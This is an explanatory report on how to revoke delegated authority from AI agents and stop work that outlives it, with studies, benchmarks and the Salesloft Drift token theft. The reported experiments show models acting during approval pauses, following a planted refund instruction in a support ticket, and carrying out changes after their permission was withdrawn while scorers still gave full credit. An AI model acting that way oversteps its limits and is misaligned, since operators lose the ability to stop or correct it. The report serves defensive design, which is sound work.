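Here 0 means valid and 1 means revoked. If Ana's token has position 3, a supplier that downloads the list will reject the token. A list with two bits per token can also mark a token as suspended. At one bit each, a million tokens take 125 kilobytes, and the list compresses well when the server has revoked only a few. The server signs the list, so any web host can distribute it.

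The authorization server sees that Supplier A has downloaded a list, but not which of the tokens on it the supplier is checking. A dishonest server could defeat this protection by giving every token its own list. A supplier could also misuse a list. For example, Supplier A could keep Ana's position after the sale and check it every day to find out when she ends the grant.

Two values control how long a supplier keeps its copy. The supplier must stop relying on the list after its expiry time, `exp`, and should look for a newer version after the period `ttl`. Suppose the server publishes a new list every minute and sets `ttl` to a minute. Ana withdraws her grant just after one publication, and Supplier A downloads that outdated list just before the next. If the supplier keeps its copy for a full minute, it accepts the withdrawn token for almost two minutes. Looker and colleagues recommend this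 timing because it spreads the downloads out. For critical uses, they describe counting the minute from the list's publication instead. That roughly halves the worst delay, but many suppliers may then download at the same moment.

An example in the draft sets `ttl` to 12 hours. That might suit an identity document that rarely changes, but a fast agent could make hundreds of thousands of calls in that time. The Internet Engineering Task Force has approved the draft, and in November 2026 editors were preparing it for publication as a standard.

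### Pushed events

The authorization server can notify suppliers instead of waiting for them to ask. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced final versions of two specifications for this in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework covers how organisations deliver security events to one another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what some of those events mean.

CAEP covers "human or robotic users", so it can apply to agents. After Ana withdraws the purchasing agent's authority, the authorization server could send each supplier a signed "session revoked" event that identifies the agent's session. Another event type reports a changed value in a token, so Ana could lower her limit from 400 euros to 200 without ending the job. But none of CAEP's eight event types is specific to delegation, so Ana's server and her suppliers would have to agree on how to identify one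 grant in a chain. Each supplier's software would also have to act on the event.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) distinguishes the time a credential is withdrawn from the time the server issues the event reporting it. In one made-up example, the two are 168 seconds apart. A supplier that records both times can later identify the orders it accepted between them.

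The main weakness of pushed events is that a supplier that receives none can't tell whether nothing happened or an event was lost. Regular test messages help, because a supplier that misses one knows the connection has failed. Organisations also have to implement the events in compatible ways. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the profile for this is unfinished. Its final review opened in July 2026, and in September the working group decided to change the profile and restart the review.

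### Epochs and leases

An epoch is a version number on a grant. Suppose every token in Ana's job carries epoch 7. When she withdraws the grant, the authorization server raises the epoch to 8, and any supplier that has received the new number rejects tokens with epoch 7. The supplier stores one number per grant instead of a list of cancelled tokens. This also works for tokens that the purchasing agent created offline for its sub-agents, which the authorization server has never seen, as long as they keep the original grant's epoch. The supplier should never replace a higher epoch with a lower one, or an attacker could restore the grant by replaying an old message.

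OAuth's revocation and introspection standards don't define epochs. The supplier also has to learn of a new epoch through a query, a list or an event, so using epochs makes the revocation message shorter but doesn't deliver it sooner. A new epoch also cancels every token in the job. If Ana wanted to stop only the ordering sub-agent, the price sub-agent would need a new token too, unless each had its own epoch.

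A lease is a permission that lapses unless somebody keeps renewing it. Ana's office computer could send the suppliers a short signed renewal every 30 seconds. To withdraw the grant, she stops the renewals, and no supplier has to receive a cancellation. This also protects her if the computer crashes or loses its connection, since her agents then stop within 30 seconds. However, a brief fault in the office network also interrupts legitimate purchases, and an unsupervised renewal program may keep extending a grant that Ana has forgotten.

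### How many calls get through

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a proposal for withdrawing authority from networks of agents, suggest budgeting for the number of operations that an agent can perform after a withdrawal. Their estimate multiplies the agent's rate by the token's lifetime plus the delay in spreading the news. Differences between clocks add a third term:

```
calls after withdrawal ≤ rate × (lifetime or cache time + delivery delay + clock error)
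```

The table gives the worst case for each method when an agent makes 5 calls a second, excluding delivery delay and clock error. The last column gives the load on an authorization server that serves 10,000 such agents, each using one supplier.

| Method | Calls by one agent after withdrawal | Requests to the server per second |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 18,000 | 3 |
| Five-minute token | 1,500 | 33 |
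| Status list published every minute | 600 | 17, if 1,000 suppliers download it |
| Status answer cached for 10 seconds | 50 | 1,000 |
| Query on every call | None, except calls that have just passed the check | 50,000 |

The one-hour figure assumes that Ana withdraws the grant just after the server issues a token. If she withdraws it at a random moment, the token has half an hour left on average, enough for 9,000 calls.

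Clock error matters most for short tokens. With the five-minute tolerance in Cruz's draft, a supplier could accept a five-minute token for ten minutes, which doubles the exposure to 3,000 calls. The same tolerance raises the exposure for a one-hour token by 8 percent, to 19,500 calls. A cached answer avoids the problem because the supplier times it on its own clock. But if Ana's withdrawal takes two seconds to reach the machine that answers queries, the exposure rises from 50 calls to 60.

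Sweeney's draft requires the server to cancel a token within 1 second and all tokens derived from it within 5 seconds. At 5 calls per second each, the agent could make 5 calls before losing access and each of its sub-agents could make 25, so an agent with 20 sub-agents could still produce about 500 calls. Sweeney reports no measurements, but the targets are plausible because every request passes through the server that records the cancellation.

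Checking every call takes 4.3 billion queries a day in this example, but most calls probably don't need a check. If Ana's agents read thousands of prices but place only three orders, a supplier that checks only orders makes three queries and still stops any purchase after she withdraws their credentials. The shared ledger limits how much her agents can spend but not what they can read, so an agent with access to the office's invoices might copy all of them before a one-hour token expired.

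### When the supplier cannot find out

A supplier that asks for a token's status may get no answer. Looker and colleagues recommend rejecting a token if any part of the status check fails. Bucci and colleagues also favour refusal, but observe that most systems continue when they can't complete a check. Bucci and colleagues accept exceptions for emergency access, safety-critical systems and cases where refusing would do more harm than continuing. Each exception has to be designed and justified in advance.

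Refusing Ana's order only delays the toner, but refusing an agent that adjusts a patient's medication could be more dangerous than relying on an hour-old permission. Withdrawals are rare, but that is not a good reason to accept a token of unknown status, because an attacker may have caused the outage to keep using a withdrawn grant.

A supplier that loses contact can also rely on the last known status for a limited time, such as 60 seconds. At 5 calls a second, that would allow up to 300 more calls. If the supplier holds orders until it reconnects, it has to check the grant again before releasing them.

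Even with a perfect connection, a request can race a withdrawal. Ana may click "cancel" just as an order reaches the supplier, and because two machines are involved, there may be no fact about which came first. Bucci and colleagues treat this race as unavoidable and ask only that services act promptly on changes and don't assume that an earlier status still holds. A supplier can reduce the risk of acting on an outdated status by checking it immediately before committing the order.

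### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

All these delays start when someone withdraws a grant. In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens for much longer than any of these delays because nobody had yet cancelled the tokens. They belonged to Drift, a website chat assistant that customers had connected to other services. Salesloft, which owned Drift, later said the intruders had been in its GitHub account, where it kept source code, between March and June. The intruders then reached Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens.

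| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Earliest known use of the tokens to export data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, a provider of sales databases |
| 9 August | The attackers use tokens from Drift's email connection to read a few Google Workspace mailboxes |
| 18 August | Last date in Google's initial account of the Salesforce thefts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
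| 26 August | Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes its findings |
| 28 August | Google warns that the theft also affected Drift's connections to other services |

Google estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. Twelve days passed between the first known theft and the revocation, long enough for an attacker making 5 calls a second to make more than 5 million calls. Shortening the revocation delay from an hour to a second would therefore have made little difference. Short-lived access tokens would not have ended the theft if the attackers could renew them with stolen refresh tokens. Tying the tokens to a key that the attackers did not have would have been a better defence.

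The attackers also searched the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys. Revoking Drift's tokens did not invalidate those credentials, because they came from other grants, so each customer had to find and replace its own.

### Ending authority when a subtask ends

Some authority can end without anybody noticing a problem. PORTICO, a system for coding agents, gives an agent temporary permission for part of a job and removes it when that part is complete. In Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, the running example is an agent that has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file, its test and the command that runs the test:

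1. The agent finds that it also needs to edit a second file, and requests access.
2. PORTICO compares the request with a task contract, which people wrote beforehand. The contract allows that file for this purpose, so PORTICO creates a handle, a reference that works only for that file and that period.
3. The agent edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's list of available actions.
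5. If the agent tries to use the old handle, PORTICO refuses.

The signal in step 4 has to come from a trusted source, such as the program that runs the tests. PORTICO ignores the agent's own statement that it has finished. Similarly, Ana's grant could end permission to order toner when a supplier confirms the purchase, which would prevent the "ghost execution" that Bucci and colleagues describe.

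Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread the file, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, while the version without revocation permitted them all. In a scripted test of six forbidden writes, PORTICO blocked all six and the other version carried them all out. The results were the same in six further cases with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, which covered file changes, changes to version-control data and network connections.

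These tests are small, and the ten runs aren't independent because some repeat the same tasks. The result also follows almost directly from the design, since the system is built to reject cancelled handles. The experiment is useful mainly because it isolates revocation, showing that a system can grant exactly the right permission at the right time and still leave it available afterwards.

The protection works only if every action passes through PORTICO, its catalogue correctly describes what each tool call does, and it checks the handle again just before the action takes effect. The contract must also be correct, because PORTICO enforces it as written, including any mistakes. Cancelling a handle does not erase what the agent has already read, so a file's contents may remain in the model's context.

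Closing access early can also prevent agents from finishing their tasks. On tasks that often needed temporary permissions, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permissions. A version that could not grant extra permissions completed only 21 percent. In tests on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 task-model combinations, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission before the agent finished, with no trusted way to reopen it, and some agents did not ask for a new one.

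Hiding a cancelled permission from the agent may have a smaller benefit, but it is unclear whether this reduces forbidden requests. In four tasks, agents made 67 such requests when PORTICO showed them only their current permissions, and 84 when they could see a broader set. PORTICO's rules blocked all of them in both cases. A second comparison found the opposite, with 48 blocked requests under the narrow view and 39 under the broad one.

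### Three choices in a chain

When Ana withdraws the purchasing agent's grant, she also has to decide what happens to its sub-agents. *Revocations* (2001), an access control study by Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, classifies the possibilities. Cramer and Casini's *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* describes the classification's three choices, which combine into eight ways to revoke a permission.

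| Question | Narrower withdrawal | Broader withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to permissions that the agent has passed on? | Local: they remain | Global: they end too |
| What happens to the same permission if the agent also has it from somebody else? | Weak: it remains | Strong: it ends too, if the other lender's authority depends on the person withdrawing |
| Can somebody grant the permission again? | Delete: yes | Negative: a standing ban overrides new grants |

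The right kind of withdrawal depends on the reason for it. Cramer and Casini contrast an employee who moves to another job with one who has abused their rights. Permissions the first employee gave colleagues can stay, but those from the second are suspect. If Ana replaces the purchasing agent with a newer version, a local withdrawal lets the old agent's sub-agents finish their work. If an attacker has taken over the agent, she needs a global withdrawal and a standing ban to stop another compromised agent from restoring its access.

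Cramer and Casini also found cases in which the original definitions make the outcome depend on the order of events. Suppose Ana has given price access to both the purchasing agent and the price sub-agent. She makes a strong, global deletion of the purchasing agent's access just as that agent tries to grant the same access to the sub-agent. If the deletion comes first, the sub-agent keeps the access Ana gave it directly, but if the grant comes first, it loses even that access. Software agents could often delegate and revoke within the same second, which people seldom do.

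Deleting a permission can also be hard to undo. If an administrator wrongly deletes an agent's permission and then loses the right to make such deletions, the agent still has no access until somebody grants the permission again. Cramer and Casini record strong withdrawals as bans instead. A ban stops working when the person who imposed it loses the power to do so, and the original permission takes effect again.

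### Sparing an agent that has another source of authority

Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben both authorise a shared price-search agent, which passes some of its work to a translation agent. If Ana withdraws her grant, both agents should keep working for Ben, but a system that cancels everything below her grant would stop them. If the translation agent belonged to another company, a system that cancelled only agents in Ana's own organisation could leave it active even when nobody else had authorised it.

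VERA defines which agents should lose their authority:

```
agents to cancel = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

G is the network of grants, and e is the withdrawn grant. The function reach returns every agent connected to a trusted starting point, such as Ana or Ben, by a chain of valid grants. The backslash means "except", so the formula selects the agents that had a valid chain before the withdrawal but have none after it. A computer can find them by tracing the network twice, once with the grant and once without it.

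Systems have to apply the formula to simultaneous withdrawals as a group. Suppose Ana and Ben withdraw their grants at the same moment. If a system checks each withdrawal separately, the price-search agent still appears to have the other person's grant, so the system cancels nothing, although nobody authorises the agent any longer. Liu and colleagues found that handling withdrawals separately left at least one agent wrongly active in about 21 percent of 39,991 randomly generated cases, each with two to four withdrawals.

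They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems, and replayed the withdrawal of individual grants. In 320 withdrawals, an agent had a second source of authority. VERA kept the agent running in every case, whereas cancelling everything below the withdrawn grant always stopped it. Cancelling only within one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should also have taken effect in another.

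Liu and colleagues use VERA's own definition as the correct answer, so VERA's perfect score is expected. How often agents share authority in practice is more informative. Agents did so in 13 of the 25 combinations, but the researchers had written those workflows. The researchers also examined the code of 28 public applications and found a component with more than one parent in 31 of 47 graphs. Those graphs show how work flows between components, which is only indirect evidence of how people would grant authority.

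With VERA, a supplier can verify the result without contacting a central server. The lender's organisation signs each grant, and the borrower's organisation signs a complete list of the grants it has accepted. The second signature prevents anyone from leaving out Ben's grant to make the shared agent look unauthorised. VERA rejected all 260 such attempts in the LangGraph tests. Verification took just under half a second for a network of 2,000 agents, and a supplier would do it once per withdrawal instead of on every call.

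VERA does not send withdrawal notices, so its users still need one of the methods above. Its formula also assumes that one valid grant is enough to confer authority. If a payment needed approval from both Ana and Ben, losing either approval should end the authority, so the formula would have to change.

If the shared agent keeps running after Ana's grant is withdrawn, it may continue her job under Ben's authority. Zhu and Wang therefore require the system to explicitly move the agent's work to a grant that is sufficient without Ana's. If Ben had authorised only price searches for his own project, his grant would not cover Ana's search, which would have to stop.

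This is easier to enforce if the agent has a separate token for each grant. Ana's withdrawal then cancels her token and everything derived from it, without affecting Ben's. When an agent has narrowed its token offline and the supplier receives the whole chain, cancelling Ana's original token invalidates the chain. The authorization server could cancel a single sub-agent's offline token only if the agent that created it reported it when handing over the work. Otherwise, that agent could set the token to expire within minutes.

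## Stopping work that outlives a revoked credential

Suppose Ana withdraws the agents' authority at 10:00 on Wednesday, and every supplier rejects their tokens within a second. At 09:58, the ordering sub-agent had already sent Supplier A an order for 90 euros of toner. Supplier A checked the token, accepted the order and queued it, because its warehouse system places orders at noon. At noon, a program places the order without checking the token again. Ana gets the toner she tried to cancel, even though the revocation worked.

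### What can continue without the token

| What remains | How it could still affect Ana |
|---|---|
| Queued message | Supplier A places the toner order at noon |
| Scheduled job | A weekly paper order goes out on Thursday |
| Reservation | Supplier B turns reserved stock into a sale when the hold ends |
| Derived credential | The sub-agent keeps using a session key it received in exchange for its token |
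| Accepted request | A payment provider completes a charge it has already started |
| Cached result | An agent rereads a saved invoice after losing access to the original |

The usual signs that an agent has stopped are weak evidence that its work has ended. Zhu and Wang describe a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and detects that the agent's program has exited, yet a message already in another company's queue can still turn a reservation into a purchase. In the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, cancellation is a request that the receiving system tries to carry out, so a confirmation does not prove that the work has ended.

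### The commit point

To be in time, Ana's withdrawal must come before the commit point, the moment after which the requester can no longer call an action back. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) gives the examples of handing an email over for delivery and sending the request that captures a payment. For Ana's toner, the commit point is noon, when Supplier A places the order. Accepting the request at 09:58 was not the commit point, because Supplier A could still have removed it from the queue.

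The outcome therefore depends on whether the withdrawal or the order reaches Supplier A's ordering service first. Checking the token at 09:58 and placing the order at noon leaves a time-of-check to time-of-use gap of about two hours. A second check immediately before placing the order would shorten the gap to milliseconds. To close it, the supplier has to check the grant and place the order in one indivisible step, so that a withdrawal takes effect either before both or after both.

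A fence applies this check to a withdrawn grant. Once Supplier A has installed a fence, its ordering service refuses every action that relies on the grant, including actions that arrived before the fence.

### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that runs the model's tool calls and provides controls for stopping them. An agent can pause for a person's approval, and a developer can cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan tested four guarantees that these controls appear to offer:

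1. While a run waits for approval, none of its protected actions takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. Resuming a paused run does not repeat an action.
4. Once the caller learns that a run has been cancelled or timed out, none of its remaining actions takes effect.

The guarantees come from the controls' names, their documentation and advice to developers, not from a formal specification. The results therefore show that the controls behave differently from what operators would expect, and some of that behaviour may be deliberate.

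The tests used no language model. Each was a very small program in which only the control under test varied, and an "action" was a log entry. A failure therefore had to come from the framework, not a model's mistake.

| Framework | Action during an approval pause | Repeated action after resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
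| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No such pause | Not tested | Yes | The action finishes before the caller learns of the timeout |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test. All five frameworks that have one let another action take effect during the pause, because they run independent branches of a job in parallel and pause only the branch awaiting approval.

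Suppose Ana's agent needs her approval to buy a 120-euro desk lamp. It requests that approval and, in the same step, orders toner on a parallel branch. The run is officially paused, but the toner order goes through while Ana is reading the request. If she replies that she wants nothing bought today, the toner has already been ordered.

Answering the approval request faster would not help. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval pause. All 577 actions on parallel branches of the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 694 actions that were scheduled for later steps or depended on the approval did. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

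Cancellation often fails because the framework stops waiting for a tool without stopping the tool. In the Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread. LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK cancelled cleanly when the tool used Python's built-in system for interruptible tasks. Cancellation failed for the same kind of code in JavaScript, which cannot interrupt a task from outside. An operator pressing "cancel" would not normally know which kind of tool was running.

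Whether a resumed run repeats actions depends on how the framework restores it. LangGraph and LangGraph.js restart the interrupted step from its beginning, so anything the step did before the pause happens again. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK save completed work, so they do not repeat it. Temporal, an engine for long-running jobs that Khan tested for comparison, also avoids repeats but still lets a parallel branch act during a pause, and its documentation does not suggest that a pause would stop the branch.

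Khan argues that no small adjustment can fix the approval pause. If the pause stops only one of several parallel branches, the framework must make every other branch with an outside effect wait, let those branches act, or send each action through a check that does not depend on the order in which branches run.

### How often models cause the failure

A framework can let an action through during a pause only if the model's plan schedules the action in parallel with the pause. Khan tested four models on three tasks likely to produce such plans. In the triggering pattern, the model made a consequential call and a harmless lookup in the same turn, and LangGraph ran the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another.

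| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Whenever a model produced the pattern, the action took effect during the pause. The tests without a model had already shown that LangGraph behaves this way, so the 215 runs mainly measure how these models plan.

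On ordinary benchmark tasks, models mostly avoided the pattern. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, GPT-4o and Claude produced 431 turns with tool calls. Of these, 71 contained a protected action, and none of those 71 also included a harmless lookup. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. However, GPT-4o made two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 turns with protected actions, while Claude never did.

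That habit offers little protection when a job contains several independent actions. On five such jobs, including deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o issued both actions together in all 500 runs. An attacker can also trigger this behavior. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o produced the dangerous combination in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

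Most of these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The framework failures do not depend on the model, although later versions of the frameworks may have fixed some of them. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, such as a cancelled job that ran to completion. None described an action taking effect while somebody was deciding whether to approve it, but an operator might never notice if this happened.

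### SoundGate

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every consequential tool must consult before it acts. The tool submits an identifier for the run, a key for the action and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If it has already released this action, refuse the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
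4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework can still start Ana's toner order during the pause, but the ordering tool cannot send it without a release. If toner orders need approval, SoundGate holds this one. If Ana cancels the run, SoundGate discards the held order and rejects anything a leftover thread submits later. Branches that only read or calculate can continue.

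When the 1,200 live runs went through SoundGate, no action took effect during a pause. A trial on 20 τ-bench tasks tested whether SoundGate would interfere with legitimate work. SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent submitted and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, while a whole task took 30 to 40 seconds. Connecting a Python framework required a 22-line wrapper around its tools and no change to the framework's code.

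These results depend on complete mediation, because SoundGate cannot stop a tool that never calls it. If a developer forgets to wrap the ordering tool, it sends orders directly, without an error. Khan therefore also tested operating-system rules that let a tool's program connect only to SoundGate. An unwrapped tool then gets a network error, which a developer is likely to notice. Tools that act through shared files or memory need further restrictions.

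The formal proofs cover a model of SoundGate's rules. Khan compared that model with the running code over 12 million operations. Earlier random testing had found a serious error. If a tool resubmitted a held action and marked it as needing no approval, SoundGate released it, and a later approval could release it again. The current version keeps the original hold.

SoundGate would not have stopped the order Ana queued at 09:58. Her grant was valid then, so the tool would have received its release and sent the order. By 10:00 the order was at Supplier A, and only a fence there could stop it.

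### Establishing that nothing can still happen

Ana's agents may have left work at both suppliers, a delivery company and a payment provider. She needs to know when none of it can commit any more. Zhu and Wang call this condition root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant, here Ana's, and quiescence means that nothing can take effect under it any longer. Work that somebody else has authorised can continue. Their protocol has five steps:

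1. **Raise the epoch.** The authorization server raises the epoch of Ana's grant from 7 to 8. In the same transaction, it fixes a list of every service and message route through which the grant could act, and of every message already sent under epoch 7.
2. **Stop new grants.** From that moment, the server refuses to issue, extend or pass on authority under epoch 7. Existing work can still reach a supplier.
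3. **Fence each service.** Each service on the list installs a fence at its own commit point and refuses every later action that relies on epoch 7. For each relevant action that it accepted before the fence, it issues a signed receipt.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message on the list must have exactly one recorded outcome. A service accepted it into work that the check covers, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
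5. **Return a verdict.** A verifier combines the reports and answers yes, no or indeterminate.

The fourth step is needed because separate reports can miss a message in transit. Suppose Supplier A reports that it has nothing waiting to go to the delivery company and then sends a booking. The delivery company reports an empty inbox just before the booking arrives. Both reports are true, but the work is still under way. The protocol matches sent and received messages by identifier, because matching only the totals could let a duplicate of one message hide the loss of another.

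Services install their fences at different times, so an order can commit after Ana's withdrawal but before Supplier A installs its fence. The protocol permits this if Supplier A provides a receipt. A "yes" therefore means that nothing more can happen and that the records account for everything relevant that already happened.

| Ana's queued toner order | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The order is in the queue and Supplier A has no fence | No, because the order can still commit |
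| Supplier A's fence covers the queued order, and every other service has reported | Yes, without waiting until noon |
| Supplier A placed the order just before its fence and issued a receipt, and every other service has reported | Yes, but Ana has bought the toner |
| The sub-agent sent the order, but complete records show no outcome for it | No, because the message may still arrive |
| Supplier A has finished, but Supplier B does not answer | Indeterminate |

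If the verifier has proof that some work remains open, the answer is "no" even when other reports are missing. Otherwise, a missing or contradictory report makes the answer "indeterminate". Waiting without new evidence never changes "indeterminate" to "yes".

Zhu and Wang prove that a "yes" is correct if the list of services is complete, every service enforces its fence and the records are honest. They also prove that if a service offers neither a full account of its pending work nor a fence, an outsider cannot always tell a finished job from one that is about to act. Ana would get "indeterminate", perhaps permanently, for a supplier that offers only an ordinary API key. A gateway could block new orders to that supplier but could not establish what the supplier will do with orders it has already accepted.

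The tests isolated the effect of the fence. A worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a request to cancel it, and tried to carry it out anyway. The action succeeded in both cases that relied on cancellation alone, and also when the system raised the epoch but installed no fence. When the system raised the epoch and installed the fence, the service refused the action in both cases, as well as after a restart and when a program was using an outdated copy of the records.

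All 17 test cases produced the specified outcome. A separately written checker accepted all 17 recorded traces and rejected all 44 that Zhu and Wang had deliberately altered. The tests ran on a local system with no outside provider, so they show that the software follows a specified model, but not that real providers could deploy it or would report their pending work accurately.

### Checking authority at the moment of commitment

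A fence detects that Ana has withdrawn her grant, but an order can lose its authority in other ways. The price may have changed since she approved it, or the agent may have altered the order. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes that a service should act only if five conditions hold at the commit point:

| Condition | For Ana's toner order |
|---|---|
| Live grant | Ana's approval is still in force |
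| Current facts | The toner still costs what it did when she approved it |
| Finished prerequisites | Any second approval is complete |
| Exact match | This is the order that she approved |
| Permitted route | Nobody has cancelled the part of the job that is placing the order |

All five have to come from the same approval. Suppose Ana approves toner at 90 euros, and the price rises to 110. She approves the new price, then withdraws that second approval. A service that checks each condition separately finds a live approval, the one for 90 euros, and a record with the current price of 110. It places the order at 110 euros, which no live approval covers.

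Mismatches between approval and action have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security advisories for the agents OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments the approval screen had hidden. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as an approved script that somebody rewrote before it ran. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the collection cannot show how common such faults are.

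Telling the agent about a change helps, but not reliably enough. Santos-Grueiro ran an experiment with 18 tasks whose instructions allowed an action only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions during the task. The table shows how often each model completed the task with an unauthorised action when the service did not check.

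| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some requests. In many of the runs without a signal, the agent could not discover the change. In others, rereading the record would have revealed it, but the models still often went ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model that regularly used the status tool after a change. A notice can also come too late. This happened in most of Qwen's errors, because Qwen had sent the action together with the preparation for it.

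Ordinary measures of success can miss such errors. On three τ-bench tasks, four of the five models made every requested change after losing their authority, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full credit because it compared only the final database with the expected one.

CommitGate, the system in the paper, looks for one complete approval and passes it to the service, which checks it again in the same transaction as the action. In a coding test where the service did not check the grant, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published all 12 of their changes to a live system after losing permission. With the check, they published none to the live system. In 11 of those 12 runs, they published instead to a test system, which had its own approval and which their instructions named as the fallback. CommitGate's decision took between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler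 authorisation check.

Ana's case is harder because the authorization server holds her approval and Supplier A places the order. Two companies cannot easily put both records into one transaction. Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact order. The authorization server checks Ana's approval and issues the permit, and Supplier A uses up the permit as it places the order.

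If Ana withdraws her approval after the server issues the permit, the order can still go through until the permit expires. Allowing for clock differences, the delay is at most:

```
lifetime of the permit + 2 × clock error
```

A shorter lifetime reduces this exposure but can stop legitimate orders. In one test, 16 workers shared a single client program, and almost none of their actions finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime. With a one-second lifetime, nearly 99 percent finished before the permit expired, as long as the workers changed different records. Giving each worker its own program let more than 95 percent finish within 100 milliseconds. A supplier could therefore speed up its software before accepting longer permits. If Ana needs a withdrawal to take effect immediately, the supplier must be able to cancel permits or coordinate each order with the authorization server.

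### What an agent remembers about a withdrawn grant

An agent that runs for weeks may keep a summary of its permissions instead of their full history. Even a correct summary can lead to the wrong decision after a permission is withdrawn. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export. Before the export runs, the organisation withdraws its grant to the agent's manager. The export should stop if the agent's authority came only through the manager, but it may continue if the organisation also authorised the agent directly.

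In Ana's case, the note "the price sub-agent may read prices" has the same weakness. It doesn't record whether the permission came only from the purchasing agent or also from Ana. That determines whether the sub-agent must stop when she withdraws the purchasing agent's grant.

The number of possible histories grows quickly. Suppose Ana authorises one agent, which authorises a second, and so on down a line of N agents. Any agent in the line, or Ana herself, may also have granted access directly to agents further down. These extra grants do not change who has access today, but they affect who keeps it after a withdrawal. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants, each either present or absent, so the number of different histories is:

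```
2^(N(N − 1)/2)
```

For ten agents, that is about 35 trillion histories with identical current permissions. A database can distinguish them with only 45 bits, but a short prose summary can easily omit the one grant that matters.

Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of cases that had the same current permissions but required opposite decisions after the same withdrawal. A model had to get both cases right to succeed on a pair. With the full history, GPT-5.6 succeeded on 30 of 32 pairs. With a summary of at most 256 tokens, it succeeded on none, because the two summaries in each pair were identical and no reasoning could recover the lost information.

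Models also made mistakes when they maintained the records themselves. Qwen3.6 answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly from its own notes, compared with 94 from an exact list of grants. Gemma 4 answered 61 correctly from its notes and 88 from the list. The exact list would have fitted within the space allowed for notes. In one group of tests, Gemma kept some grants but dropped the grants they depended on.

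It is safer to keep the full record of grants outside the model and check it before every action. In another test, four open models each answered at most 2 of 16 pairs correctly from summaries, but 15 or 16 when a trusted service gave them the current decision. Choi and colleagues also ran Qwen with an advisory check and with one the system enforced. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions each time. All eight took effect when the check was advisory, and none did when it was enforced.

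### Completed effects and disclosed information

If Supplier A placed the toner order just before installing its fence, Ana has to cancel the order or return the goods. Either is a new action that needs its own authority. Her purchasing agent cannot do either under the withdrawn grant, so Ana must act herself or issue a new grant that covers only that action. Zhu and Wang similarly treat compensation as separate authorised work, which their verdict does not include. Compensation may also be incomplete, since the supplier could charge for the return or refuse it.

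Some actions have several stages, and only the last is hard to reverse. For example, a shop may reserve money on a card and collect it later. Khan recommends asking for human approval at the stage that can't be undone. If Ana approves the reservation but rejects the collection, SoundGate can stop the collection, but somebody still has to release the reserved money. Supplier A could also hold each order for ten minutes before placing it. This would make the commit point later and give Ana more time to change her mind, but it would delay every order.

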